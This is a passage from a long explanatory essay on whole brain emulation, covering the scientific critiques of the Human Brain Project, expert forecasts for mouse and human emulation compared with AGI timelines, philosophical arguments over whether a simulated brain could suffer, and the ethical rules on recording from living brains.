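Many of the critics thought that simulating a brain in detail was the wrong way to understand it, even in a well-managed project. Edvard Moser, a Nobel laureate who signed the letter, told Tim Requarth for Nautilus' *The Big Problem With “Big Science” Ventures* that a simulation has to begin with a hypothesis about how the brain works. Eve Marder, who worked on the lobster study, thinks a model should simplify a system to reveal general principles. She argues that modellers who try to include everything will have to invent many details, and their model will be "as complex as the biological system, but wrong".

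Requarth adds that the right level of detail depends on the question. A researcher might have to simulate molecules to study a drug that acts on neurotransmitters, but only cells to study how a network produces thought. Weather forecasters can ignore individual molecules because physicists have a theory that links them to pressure and temperature. Neuroscientists have no comparable theory of the brain.

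Colombo (2016), in *Why build a virtual brain?*, argues that people who run large simulations currently learn more about their computers than about brains. Simulating millions of neurons shows where a machine runs short of memory, communication speed or power, and engineers can use the brain as a standard of comparison. This fits the supercomputer runs in which teams checked only speed and memory use. It fits the microcircuit less well, since the calcium result was about rat cortex. (The journal accepted his paper in May 2015, before the microcircuit appeared.) But he also argues that explaining intelligent behaviour requires hypotheses about what circuits compute, and the microcircuit included none.

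Stiefel and Brooks (2019), in *Why is There No Successful Whole Brain Simulation (Yet)?*, set out four challenges:

- Projects to simulate whole mammal brains usually have no clear hypothesis to test.
- Modellers have too little data to fix the parameters, as work on the lobster's ganglion and the worm shows.
- Nervous systems have several levels of organisation, from molecules up to the whole brain, and scientists study each with different methods and concepts that are hard to combine.
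- Each animal's brain is closely adapted to the way that animal lives.

The lack of a hypothesis is a serious problem for a project that aims to explain the brain, but less so for one that aims to copy it. If Sandberg and Bostrom are right, an accurate copy needs no theory of thought. The shortage of data affects both aims, and matching a brain's normal activity does not make up for it because of parameter degeneracy. The problem of levels would be much smaller if the brain had scale separation, because modellers could then leave out the lower levels. The last challenge seems the easiest to address, because modellers can give a simulated brain a body and realistic surroundings, as the BAAIWorm team did for part of the worm's nervous system.

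Modellers reply that combining data shows what is missing or wrong. Markram and colleagues found that published estimates of the number of neurons in a cubic millimetre of cortex ranged from 40,000 to 80,000, too few to account for the number of synapses. They counted again and got about 109,000. Their simulated synapses also produced responses that were too weak, so they concluded that earlier experiments had underestimated synaptic strengths two- to threefold. Other recent studies had also suggested this.

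The error in the cell counts is a strong argument for combining data, because each of the old measurements looked plausible until someone tried to fit them together. It is a weaker argument for simulating a whole brain, because the error emerged from comparing numbers of cells and synapses, which researchers can do without simulating any activity.

Another argument for detailed models is that modellers can remove a detail to test whether it matters, which they can't do with a simple model that omits it from the start. Markram and colleagues tried a version of this by silencing parts of the microcircuit. Silencing the upper layers of the cortex pushed the network towards synchronised firing, and silencing the deeper layers did the opposite.

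Erin McKiernan raises a difficulty with this approach in Scientific American's *Challenges in Simulating a Human Brain*. Complex behaviour probably results from many components interacting, and a model of a whole brain would have too many combinations to test. The test also depends on the model's accuracy. If modellers guessed the strength of a synapse, that synapse may matter in the brain even if removing it doesn't change the simulation. Removing detail therefore works best in small circuits where experimenters can repeat the test on living tissue, as the Blue Brain team did with calcium.

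### Bad management or missing science

The conflicts of interest in the Human Brain Project were failures of management that ordinary safeguards could have prevented. It is less clear whether a well-run project would have met its scientific goal. The graphene project, which had the same funder and a similar budget, avoided controversy. Theil attributes this partly to its more open organisation, but its task was also easier, because it aimed to find commercial uses for a known material and did not have to fill large gaps in basic knowledge.

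Blue Brain is a more useful comparison for the Human Brain Project because it had the same leader and much the same approach, but was based at one institution and ran for almost twenty years. It still had to infer most of the connections in its model, and it finished with a model of an average mouse brain that was simplified in places. Better management therefore probably would not have given the Human Brain Project a realistic model of a human brain by 2023. When that project began, the worm was the only adult animal with a complete connectome.

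The ten-year promise was a separate mistake. Markram could have presented the project as a way to organise data and find gaps in it, and its leaders began to describe it that way after the open letter. Requarth found this hard to reconcile with the publicity that had won the project its funding. The promise also made a useful collection of tools look like a failure, because people judged them against a simulated human brain.

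The United States announced its own large programme, the BRAIN Initiative, three months after the European award. Many neuroscientists were sceptical of it too. The National Institute of Mental Health responded by pausing the plan while a panel of 15 brain researchers spent a year working out its aims, partly in public workshops. The panel chose to develop better tools for recording and stimulating neurons, and to have separate teams compete for the grants.

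## When experts expect human-scale emulation

Markram's ten-year promise failed, but researchers still predict dates for human brain emulation. Forecasts are much weaker evidence than experiments, but they can be informative because forecasters have to decide which obstacle will take longest to overcome. The forecasters below disagree about which one it is, and their dates for a human emulation differ by more than 75 years.

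### The 2008 roadmap

In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the earliest year in which a million dollars would buy enough computing power to emulate a human brain at each level of detail. They gave 2019 for a network of spiking neurons, which would need 10¹⁸ operations per second, and 2033 for a model with ion channels and compartments, which would need 10²².

The first date was too early. El Capitan, which is fast enough for the spiking network, cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But the delay has mattered less than one might expect, because teams with supercomputers have already run networks of that size, and these mainly lack measurements.

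People also often quote a 50 per cent chance of human emulation by 2064. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes this figure to the roadmap, while *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* attributes it to Sandberg alone. The figure is the judgement of one or two people and depends heavily on how much biological detail an emulation turns out to need.

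### Forecasts based on technological trends

Zanichelli and colleagues think emulations of brains with under a million neurons, such as those of flies, bees and small fish, could arrive "within the decade". They estimate that such a project would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. They expect a mouse emulation to cost a billion dollars or more, and a human one to cost at least ten billion and require a coalition on the scale of the Human Genome Project.

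Schons expects an accurate model of a small brain between about 2029 and 2034. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s. He calls these estimates optimistic and says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50, which would delay human emulation to as late as the end of the century. He bases the dates on conversations with experts and on trends in technology.

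Schons's date for a mouse emulation is hard to reconcile with his guide, where he writes that researchers may not be able to record a whole mouse brain until late this century, "if at all". To emulate one in the 2030s, they would have to infer most of the brain's activity from its structure and molecules, an approach he calls speculative. If that approach fails, human emulation will probably be delayed too.

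His budget is also tight. He expects a human emulation to cost tens of billions of dollars, but his rough estimate for the first human connectome alone is about $100 billion. Both figures could be right only if mapping becomes cheaper than he assumes or the emulation costs much more than his central estimate. (He allows for a cost ten times higher.)

Jun Igarashi, a Japanese researcher who works on large simulations, also extrapolated from trends in supercomputers and brain measurement. In *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends in related fields*, which *CerebroSim* cites, he expected a cellular-level simulation of a whole mouse brain around 2034, a marmoset (a small monkey) brain around 2044, and a human brain later than that. These dates are for simulations, not emulations. CerebroSim's run at human scale used random connections, so it doesn't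 show that he was too pessimistic.

### A survey of neuroscientists

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) provides the broadest set of opinions, though mostly from people who don't work on emulation. It surveyed 312 neuroscientists about how the brain stores long-term memories and whether anyone could recover them from a preserved brain.

About 70 per cent of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, rather than in molecular details. But they did not agree on which features a scan would have to capture. A majority ruled out only features at or below the scale of atoms within molecules.

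The median respondent gave a 40 per cent chance that someone could extract memories from a preserved brain, and answers about creating an emulation from one were similar. Individual answers varied widely and may have fallen into two clusters, so the median does not represent a consensus. Respondents' backgrounds made little difference, although *What are memories made of?* reports that those who considered themselves more expert on memory storage tended to give slightly lower estimates.

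The researchers also asked when emulation would become possible. The table compares the other forecasts with the median answers, which are the years by which respondents gave even odds.

| Forecaster | Small brain | Mouse | Human | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | – | – | 2064 | Depends on the detail needed |
| Igarashi | – | about 2034 | after 2044 | Computing and measurement |
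| Schons | 2029–2034 (fly or fish) | 2030s | late 2040s, or 20–50 years later | Experimental data |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues' respondents | 2045 (worm) | 2065 | 2125 | No consensus on what to capture |

Schons's forecasts differ from the neuroscientists' partly because they were predicting different things. The neuroscientists were surveyed about emulations made from a preserved brain, which would copy a particular individual. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals and to reproduce nobody's memories or personality. The gap for smaller animals is harder to explain this way. The neuroscientists' date for a worm is more than ten years later than Schons's latest date for a fly, even though a fly has hundreds of times as many neurons.

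Neither group's predictions are clearly more reliable. Schons knows the relevant technology well, but people who choose to work on emulation are probably more optimistic about it than most. The neuroscientists know how little anyone understands about memory, but many may never have considered how quickly mapping costs are falling. Nobody has much basis for predicting what will be possible in 2125.

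### Whether advanced AI will come first

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, compares these dates with forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Its author expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten (2031 to 2036), and concludes that it will almost certainly come before human emulation.

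The memo takes its emulation dates from Schons, so it doesn't independently confirm them, but it gives a reason to think they are too early. Nearly all existing models have fixed synapses, and most estimates of what an emulation would need assume them too. The memo argues that a human emulation with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories. To make one that learns, researchers would have to know how each type of neuron changes over hours and days. According to the memo, nobody has tried to work out the full rules for these changes in even one type.

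These rules are hard to measure because researchers can map a synapse only once, in dead tissue. The rules may also need to be accurate, since benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation, and a single change in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. The memo suggests that an emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble the original person on long-term drugs. That is a guess by analogy, but it is a good reason not to assume that learning will be easy to add at the end.

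The comparison with AI also depends on the author's forecast for AGI. AGI will come at least ten years before Schons's date for a human emulation if it arrives by 2036, but only just before it if it takes the full 20 years and arrives in 2046. The memo's claim that there is "essentially no overlap" is therefore too strong, though the view that AGI will come first is common. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* also reports that researchers tend not to expect the first AGI to be an emulation.

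Emulation could still come first if AI progress stalled. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that the two have different bottlenecks, so a slowdown in one would not necessarily slow the other.

The memo drew few replies. One reader agreed with its conclusion and mainly advised the author to explain how they had used AI in writing it. The author says they used the language model Claude extensively for the calculations and text. The estimates have therefore had little outside scrutiny and are best treated as rough.

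### Which obstacles AI could remove

If AGI comes first, it might make emulation much easier. The memo estimates how long the remaining work would take if AGI arrived tomorrow.

| Step | Time | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Work out how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | Lab-grown neurons take 1–3 months to mature |
| Emulate a mouse and compare it with real mice | 2–4 months | Each failed attempt costs weeks or months |
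| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Preparing the tissue alone takes several weeks |

The steps add up to 7 to 20 months, since each depends on the one before. Elsewhere the memo gives a more cautious estimate of several years. The longer estimate seems more realistic, partly because of the equipment needed. By the memo's figures, scanning a human brain in a year would take about 16,000 fast microscopes, so scanning it in two to four months would take 48,000 to 96,000. Manufacturers make a few hundred comparable microscopes a year. The figure of 16,000 also assumes that engineers can combine the speed of one existing method with the resolution of another, which nobody has yet done.

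AI can speed up the work that happens on a computer. PATHFINDER already does proofreading, and better AI could also trace neurons, fit models to recordings, write simulation software and choose the most informative experiments. But AI can't make neurons mature in a day, and researchers would still have to record living animals, stain and image tissue, and watch real mice for weeks to check that an emulated mouse learns as they do.

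Suppose an emulation project needs ten years of computer work followed by ten years of laboratory work. If AI makes the computer work ten times faster, the project takes 11 years instead of 20, and even instantaneous computer work would only reduce the total to ten. Schons similarly argues that AI will speed up some steps enormously, but that the whole process has dozens of interdependent steps.

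AI-controlled robots could, however, run thousands of laboratory experiments in parallel, and simulations of molecules might replace some experiments altogether. The memo estimates that one simulated measurement of how a synapse changes would currently cost $20,000 to $2 million, compared with $30 to $100 for a real one. A simulation records every molecule throughout, whereas a real experiment gives only a snapshot at the end. Researchers might therefore need 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than real experiments, but that doesn't yet make up for the difference in cost.

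AI could invent much more efficient simulation methods, which seems the most likely way for emulation to arrive sooner than the forecasters expect. The simulations would still need accurate data on how molecules react, and researchers would have to check the results against living neurons.

Some think the hardest part is understanding the brain, and AI might help with that in less predictable ways. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* argues that copying a brain probably requires working out how it functions. One participant in the discussion *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* argues that a scan would have to measure the density of dozens of kinds of protein across each neuron's membrane. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has a more hopeful hypothesis that the brain has only a few hundred cell types and that a neuron's shape reveals its type.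 If he is right, a wiring map would contain much of the missing information, and AI could extract it without new measurements.

AGI might also reduce the demand for human emulations. The memo estimates that running one would cost about $40,000 an hour. Even if it ran at five times human speed, each hour of work would cost $8,000, which is 40 times the memo's assumed rate for a skilled professional. If AI did the same work more cheaply, investors would have little commercial reason to pay for human emulation, which would then depend on scientific or personal motives.

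### Whether brain research could speed up AI

Brain emulation research could also influence AI development. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a project is much more likely to solve part of the problem than all of it. Solving between 5 and 95 per cent would be bad, the essay argues, because AI developers could use what researchers had learned about the brain to build more capable systems long before anyone had a faithful human emulation. The author fears that such systems could kill everyone.

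The 2026 memo estimates that a $100 million investment would bring AGI forward by less than a day. It assumes that neuroscience contributes about 3 per cent of progress in AI and that $100 million would be about 7 per cent of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.2 per cent of a year. The 3 per cent figure is plausible, since the memo finds little sign that neuroscience influenced the main advances of the past decade.

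An average does little to address the essay's concern, though, because that concern is about a rare discovery. The memo considers a 20 per cent chance per decade that neuroscience will supply a missing idea that speeds up AI by five years. On those numbers, $100 million would still bring AGI forward by only two or three days on average, but the project that found the idea would bring it forward by years.

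The risk also depends on the kind of research. One reader who replied to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* mostly agrees with the essay but thinks mapping whole brains would be beneficial, and is enthusiastic about some mapping projects. A wiring map doesn't immediately explain how a brain learns, so it seems less likely than a working theory of learning to help AI developers.

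### How far to trust the forecasts

The people who know most about emulation also have the most reason to want others to believe in it. Zanichelli and colleagues tell funders that funders could have an "outsized impact", and an early predicted date for emulation makes that appeal more attractive. They also say on their website that fewer than 500 people in the world work on brain emulation and that the field needed a survey to attract more people.

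The forecasts are not independent, because the field is so small. The memo relies on Schons, Schons thanks Sandberg in his acknowledgements, and Sandberg's praise appears on the survey's website. When these sources agree that human emulation is decades away, they are partly repeating one another.

The neuroscientists' survey is less exposed to this problem, but its authors have interests too. Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation, which is concerned with preserving people after death in the hope of reviving them later. High estimates for preserved brains would suit the foundation. But the answers came from the respondents, and a median date of 2125 does little to promote the foundation's work.

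The forecasts for small brains deserve more weight than those for humans, because they depend on fewer untested steps and people can check them sooner. If nobody has a faithful model of a fly or a young fish by 2034, Schons's dates for mice and humans should move later too, since they depend on such a model. If someone does have one, the neuroscientists were probably too pessimistic. But researchers have not agreed on a test of faithfulness, so they may disagree about whether anyone has succeeded.

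## Whether a simulated brain could be wronged

Neuroscientists limit the pain they cause to laboratory mice because most people think mice have moral status, which means that their interests count for their own sake. A faithful emulation of a mouse might have moral status too, and an experimenter who hurt it for no good reason would then wrong it. The argument for this has three premises:

- Any being that can suffer has moral status.
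- What a system experiences depends on its causal organisation, that is, on how its parts affect one another, whatever their material.
- A faithful emulation has the same causal organisation as the brain it copies.

If all three are true, a faithful emulation of a brain that can suffer can also suffer, and has moral status.

Few people reject the premise about suffering. Jeremy Bentham argued that the important question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason. Immanuel Kant thought animals do not matter in themselves, but he still condemned cruelty to them. Some philosophers allow that a being could have interests without experiences, which would make it easier for a simulation to count as something that can be wronged.

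The premise about copying depends partly on whether anyone can build a faithful emulation. In 2015 the philosopher Michele Farisco, who worked on the ethics of the Human Brain Project, doubted that anyone could, because the brain's parts change one another's behaviour and do not separate neatly into modules. If he is right, the argument may be correct but will never apply to an actual emulation. Most of the philosophical dispute is about whether experience depends on organisation.

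### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, gives the best-known argument that a simulated brain could have experiences. He holds that two systems with the same organisation, in matching states, have the same experiences. By organisation he means a system's parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on the input. The description has to be detailed enough to fix how the system would behave, and he thinks the level of neurons is probably detailed enough for a brain. Having the same organisation in this sense is close to meeting Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition of an emulation.

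He imagines replacing one neuron in a person's brain with a silicon chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did, then a second neuron, and so on until only chips remain. The person's behaviour therefore never changes. If the resulting silicon brain has no experiences, the person's experiences must have disappeared during the replacement, either suddenly or gradually.

If experience disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron could switch off someone's whole visual experience, and putting the neuron back would restore it. Chalmers points out that no known fundamental law of nature has a jump like this.

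In the gradual case, Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway through the process and has only faint experiences. At a basketball game, Joe talks about the bright red uniforms and complains of a throbbing headache, but he experiences only a pale pink and a slight twinge. He is rational and paying attention, yet wrong about almost everything he feels. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that Joe's experiences never faded, in which case the silicon brain has experiences too.

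In a second version of the argument, the silicon brain has different experiences, such as seeing blue where the person saw red. Somewhere in the series, replacing at most a tenth of the brain must then make a noticeable difference. Chalmers imagines installing the silicon version of that part beside the original neurons, with a switch between them. Each flip would turn red to blue or back, but the person could not notice, because the brain's organisation stays the same and nothing in it could register surprise. He considers this even harder to believe than Joe's case.

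Chalmers does not claim to have proved his conclusion. One objection is that people can be badly wrong about their own experiences, as when some people who lose their sight after brain damage insist that they can still see. Chalmers replies that such patients' reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen offers a way to avoid Chalmers's conclusion, but it assumes that conscious brain activity has a holistic structure. Roughly, this means that an experience belongs to a pattern of activity as a whole and is not built up neuron by neuron. Mogensen calls the need for this assumption the greatest weakness of his response.

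The replaced person's reports are also very weak evidence, because the chips preserve behaviour and the person will say that nothing has changed whether or not their experiences have faded. The argument therefore relies on the general claim that rational beings are not massively wrong about what they feel, and all the evidence for that claim comes from beings with biological brains. The argument is a good reason to doubt that silicon by itself rules out experience, but reasonable people can still disagree.

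### Reasons to deny that a simulation feels

John Searle argued that brains produce minds through their biological powers, much as stomachs digest food, and that running the right program does not reproduce those powers. On his view, there is no more reason to expect a simulated brain to feel anything than to expect a simulated storm to make things wet. The usual reply is that some simulations do produce the real thing, since a simulated calculator really adds. The storm analogy can't show whether experience is one of the things a simulation can produce.

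Searle also answered the replacement argument, suggesting that as the chips go in, the patient might realise with horror that they are going blind while hearing their own voice say "I see a red object". Chalmers replies that a new belief such as "I'm going blind" has to correspond to a change in how the brain works, and that there is no such change because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before.

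Supporters of integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, argue that even a perfect simulation of a human brain would have almost no experience on a conventional computer. They hold that a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts constrain one another's past and future states as a whole, beyond what the parts do separately. In a conventional computer, a few processors update millions of model neurons in turn, and the circuits interact physically in much the same way whatever the program. The theory does allow for experience in silicon, and a neuromorphic computer with a physical circuit for each neuron might have a great deal of it. Whether a simulated brain could suffer may therefore depend on the machine that runs it.

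Chalmers's argument also applies to this view. He imagines tiny people taking over the neurons' jobs, then fewer and fewer people sharing the work and keeping written records of the neurons' states, until one person does it all. He thinks the case for experience holds at every step as long as the causal organisation survives. A supporter of the theory would have to say that experience fades as the work is combined, although the system's reports about it stay the same. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that the theory also implies that a large, regular grid of simple logic gates could be more conscious than a person while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi accepts that such a grid would be conscious, but critics take this as a reason to reject the theory.

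The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that the replacement could even begin. A neuron has to keep itself alive as well as pass on signals, and he argues that its signalling can't be separated from its metabolism and copied alone. If he is right, no silicon chip could perfectly replace a neuron. Chalmers considers a similar objection and answers that if silicon can't do a neuron's job, his principle is still true but doesn't apply to silicon. That answer doesn't support the claim that emulations can suffer, because, as Mogensen observes, the principle is compatible with a world in which only neurons and similar cells can have the required organisation.

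A modeller could respond to Seth by simulating the metabolism as well, which would require far more computation. Seth could reply that simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive, just as Searle argued that a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Experiments could show whether a model needs metabolism to predict a brain's activity, but not whether the model feels anything.

### What experts expect

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) define digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience. They surveyed 67 people, including philosophers, AI researchers, professional forecasters and specialists in digital minds. The median estimates were a 90 per cent chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 73 per cent chance that someone will eventually create one, and a 50 per cent chance that this will happen by 2050.

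Respondents rated brain simulations differently from other systems. The table gives their median answers.

| Type of system | Could have experiences in principle | Will be the first digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulations | 88% | 15% |
| Machine learning systems, such as language models | 70% | 50% |
| Others, such as neuromorphic or quantum computers | 85% | 10% |
| No digital mind will ever exist | – | 20% |

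They thought brain simulations were the most likely to be capable of experience, but expected them to arrive late. Some cited a lack of scanning technology and computing power, and one mentioned the Human Brain Project's failure to meet its goals. The question about the first digital mind also covered only systems with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. An emulated mouse that could suffer would probably not have qualified, so the 15 per cent figure is little help in predicting whether animal emulations will raise moral problems first.

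Caviola and Saad acknowledge that their sample probably leans towards people who take digital minds seriously, because they recruited partly through groups that study the subject. They also cite a 2020 survey in which only 36 per cent of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what a system's parts do. That was still the most popular position, and someone can think a brain simulation could be conscious without being a functionalist. Chalmers, for example, thinks so while believing that consciousness is something over and above the physical. Even so, a high probability from this group is weak evidence that emulations would feel anything, though it is better evidence that the possibility deserves some attention.

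### Sandberg's principle

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, considers how people should develop emulations while the moral status of emulated animals is uncertain. His default, quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, is to assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and to treat it accordingly. By this default, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, one should assume that pinching an emulated mouse's tail is cruel too.

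He became interested in the subject when he switched off his computer one evening and realised he was deleting a neural network. He told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that he quickly concluded the network was simpler than the bacteria he was stepping on, but that a complex enough one might be worth caring about.

For emulated laboratory animals, Sandberg suggests virtual painkillers or leaving out the pain systems. These measures are sensible for an experiment on vision, for example, but would not work for research on pain itself. Pain also affects movement, attention and learning, so an emulated mouse without it would often be a poor model of real mice. Discover Magazine's *Artificial Brains May Pose a Startling Ethical Dilemma* (2023) describes the same conflict in research on lab-grown brain tissue. Scientists can learn more from tissue that closely resembles a brain, but that resemblance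 also makes using it harder to justify.

Early human emulations would probably have defects. Software that reconstructs a brain from images can miss synapses, and Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, warn that such errors could erase or distort a person's memories. They want legal and ethical standards that include a minimum set of tests of how well an emulation matches the original. *Does whole brain emulation entail…* points out that even a flawless copy could inherit a mental disorder from the original brain.

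Sandberg argues that if it would be wrong to end the life of a person in a given condition, it would be wrong to end an emulation in the same condition. Researchers might therefore have to look after a growing number of damaged emulations with no realistic hope of curing them. Running one human emulation for a year would cost about $350 million at the 2026 memo's estimate of $40,000 an hour. Pausing it would cost almost nothing and might be no worse for it than a dreamless sleep, provided that someone eventually restarts it. But Sandberg thinks it is unclear whether researchers would be entitled to store a damaged emulation while they try to make a better one.

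Switching off an emulation also differs from killing an animal. Death is usually bad partly because it can involve suffering and partly because it permanently ends experience and identity. If researchers back up an emulation on Monday, delete it on Friday and then restore the backup, it loses four days of memories. Sandberg calls this a partial death and considers it less bad than an ordinary one. If they keep no backup, the loss is much closer to that of a real death.

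An experimenter could run a painful test on a thousand copies of a simulated brain with little more effort than on one, and philosophers disagree about whether identical copies in identical states suffer a thousand times as much as one. If a human emulation were copied, people would have to decide which copy a contract binds, who is married to whom, and whether each copy can vote. An emulated person might volunteer for a lethal experiment because a backup would replace them. Current norms for self-experimentation would forbid this, though Sandberg notes that views about acceptable risk have changed over time.

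He thinks a human emulation would help settle whether software can suffer, since researchers could ask it whether it feels conscious or is in pain. This seems too hopeful. A faithful emulation would answer as the original person would, for the same reason that Joe still talks about bright red uniforms. Its answer would be evidence that the copying had worked, but people who deny that software can feel would predict the same answer.

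### Why size is a poor guide

The argument from organisation gives no reason to think that a model matters more morally than a model of a fly just because it has as many neurons as a human brain. A randomly connected network of 20 billion point neurons, the size that Golosio and colleagues estimated the JUPITER supercomputer could hold, would have roughly as many neurons as a human cortex but none of its pathways, no body, and no circuits that evolved to detect injury. It might still feel something, but Chalmers's argument gives no reason to think so, and Sandberg's principle does not apply because the network isn't a copy of any brain.

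Sandberg's principle is harder to apply to Fudan University's Digital Twin Brain, a model based on scans of Jianfeng Feng's brain. Read literally, the principle might require researchers to treat the model as they would treat him, which would be absurd for such a rough copy. It needs a minimum standard of accuracy, and nobody has agreed on one.

Accurate prediction isn't enough either. The model neurons in Wang and colleagues' digital twins do not affect one another, so the twins lack the causal organisation the argument depends on. A small model with more of that organisation might matter more morally. Sandberg has said he is worried by CyberChild, a simulated infant created by the scientist Rodney Cotterill, which had just 21 neurons in each brain region but many regions connected in a fairly complex network.

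Models of small animals may therefore raise the issue before human-sized ones do. *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2025) summarises a framework from Birch's 2024 book for classifying systems as "sentience candidates", "investigation priorities" or neither, without having to decide whether they are sentient. A sentience candidate is, roughly, a system for which the evidence makes sentience a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore. For investigation priorities, the evidence is weaker but more research is important. Birch counts all adult vertebrates and adult insects as candidates, and nematode worms, the group that includes *C. elegans*, as investigation priorities.

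These categories are for living animals, and a model does not belong in an animal's category just because it shares the animal's name. Shiu and colleagues' fly model is silent until someone activates it and cannot learn, so it seems a weak candidate. An accurate mouse emulation would be a strong candidate, because hardly anyone doubts that mice can suffer. On Schons's optimistic dates, it could arrive a decade or more before a human emulation.

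### A ban or lighter precautions

In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He argues that nobody should risk a large increase in suffering without very good reasons. Conscious machines could one day outnumber people, the harm might be irreversible, and without a good theory of consciousness or suffering nobody can calculate the risk. He also thinks preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. The ban could end early or continue past 2050, depending on what scientists learn.

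Metzinger proposes four conditions that a system must meet to suffer, including being conscious and having a conscious model of itself. Engineers who design AI systems from scratch might be able to prevent suffering by blocking any one of these conditions, but a faithful emulation of a person would copy the person's self-model. Metzinger also accepts that the research needed to understand artificial suffering might be the first to produce it.

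One problem is deciding what the ban covers. Most people who model brains don't believe they risk creating a conscious being, so they are not doing it "knowingly". In his 2024 book, Birch compares them to a drunk driver who sincerely thinks he is driving safely but is still reckless. He writes that a ban on every clear route to a sentience candidate would include any neuron-by-neuron emulation of an animal that is itself a candidate. That could cover simple models that their designers consider far from sentient, while missing the language models that have caused most of the public debate.

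A ban would also have drawbacks. If emulations feel nothing, it would protect nobody, while scientists would learn less about brains and continue to experiment on live animals that emulations might have replaced. Its supporters cannot prove that it would do any good, because no accepted test detects experience in software. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) goes further and calls the argument for the ban unsound because it rests on a category error. Caviola and Saad's respondents had mixed views about a moratorium on digital minds until 2040 but leaned slightly in favour. Supporters wanted time to prepare, while opponents feared that a delay would mean the first digital minds arrived when more was at stake.

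The lack of proof is a weaker objection to less burdensome measures. Birch leaves a moratorium open for discussion but also proposes licensing organisations whose work creates even a small risk of artificial sentience, under a code of practice that requires openness. He wants regulation in place before the technology arrives, since a breakthrough could come suddenly. He suggests rules for emulated animals similar to those for live ones. *The Interests of Digital Minds* suggests adapting the "three Rs" of animal research: replace animals where possible, reduce the number used and refine procedures to cause less distress.

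### An illustration of expected harm

A simple way to combine these considerations is to multiply the chance that a system can suffer by the hours of distress it would have if it can, and by how much an hour of its suffering matters compared with an hour of a human's. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Case | Chance that it can suffer | Hours of distress if it can | Weight of each hour | Expected harm |
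|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network of 20 billion neurons | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 experiments on a mouse emulation | 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 1,000 experiments on live mice | certain | 10,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 20,000 experiments on a mouse emulation | 1 in 10 | 200,000 | 0.1 | 2,000 |

On these numbers, the mouse emulation matters 100,000 times as much as the random network, even though the network is far larger and each hour of its suffering would count ten times as much. Because the emulation has a 1 in 10 chance of suffering, replacing live mice with it reduces the expected harm of each experiment by 90 per cent. But emulated experiments might be so easy to repeat that researchers run many more of them. If they ran ten times as many, the total expected harm would be the same as with live mice.

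The result depends heavily on that chance. If it were 88 per cent, the survey's median for brain simulations, running just 14 per cent more experiments would cancel the benefit. The 88 per cent figure is probably too high for any particular emulation, because respondents were judging whether brain simulations could have experiences in principle. Metzinger would object to choosing a number, since he considers the risk incalculable. But even without an estimate, researchers must still choose, often between an emulated experiment and one on a live mouse, which almost certainly can suffer.

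Simple precautions look worthwhile over a wide range of estimates. If a virtual painkiller prevented nine-tenths of the distress, it would cut the expected harm of the 20,000 experiments from 2,000 to 200, and little would be lost if the emulation felt nothing. Stopping the research would end the harm to emulations, but if researchers went back to using 1,000 live mice, the total harm would be 1,000.

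## Rules that already apply to brain data and brain models

The ethical rules that affect brain simulation today mostly protect the people and animals the data comes from. They limit what neuroscientists can measure in a living brain, which worsens the data shortage that already holds modellers back. Far fewer rules apply to what modellers do once the data is on a computer.

### Recording from living people

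Researchers record single neurons in people almost only during medical treatment or trials of medical implants. For example, surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures start, and some of these patients agree to take part in experiments while the electrodes are in. Opening the skull risks bleeding and infection. An ethics committee has to weigh a study's risks against its likely benefits, and a better computer model does not justify brain surgery on a healthy person. Doctors therefore place the electrodes where the patient needs them, and the recordings come from diseased brains.

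Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons with optogenetics, which involves adding a gene that makes neurons respond to light. In a person, doctors would have to deliver the gene with a virus and implant a light source in the brain, and they could probably never remove the gene. Some blind patients have received light-sensitive genes in the eye as an experimental treatment because they might regain some sight. A healthy volunteer would take on greater risks for no medical benefit. Calcium imaging, the method behind the largest recordings in mice and fish, is also unsuitable for healthy people because it normally requires an added gene.

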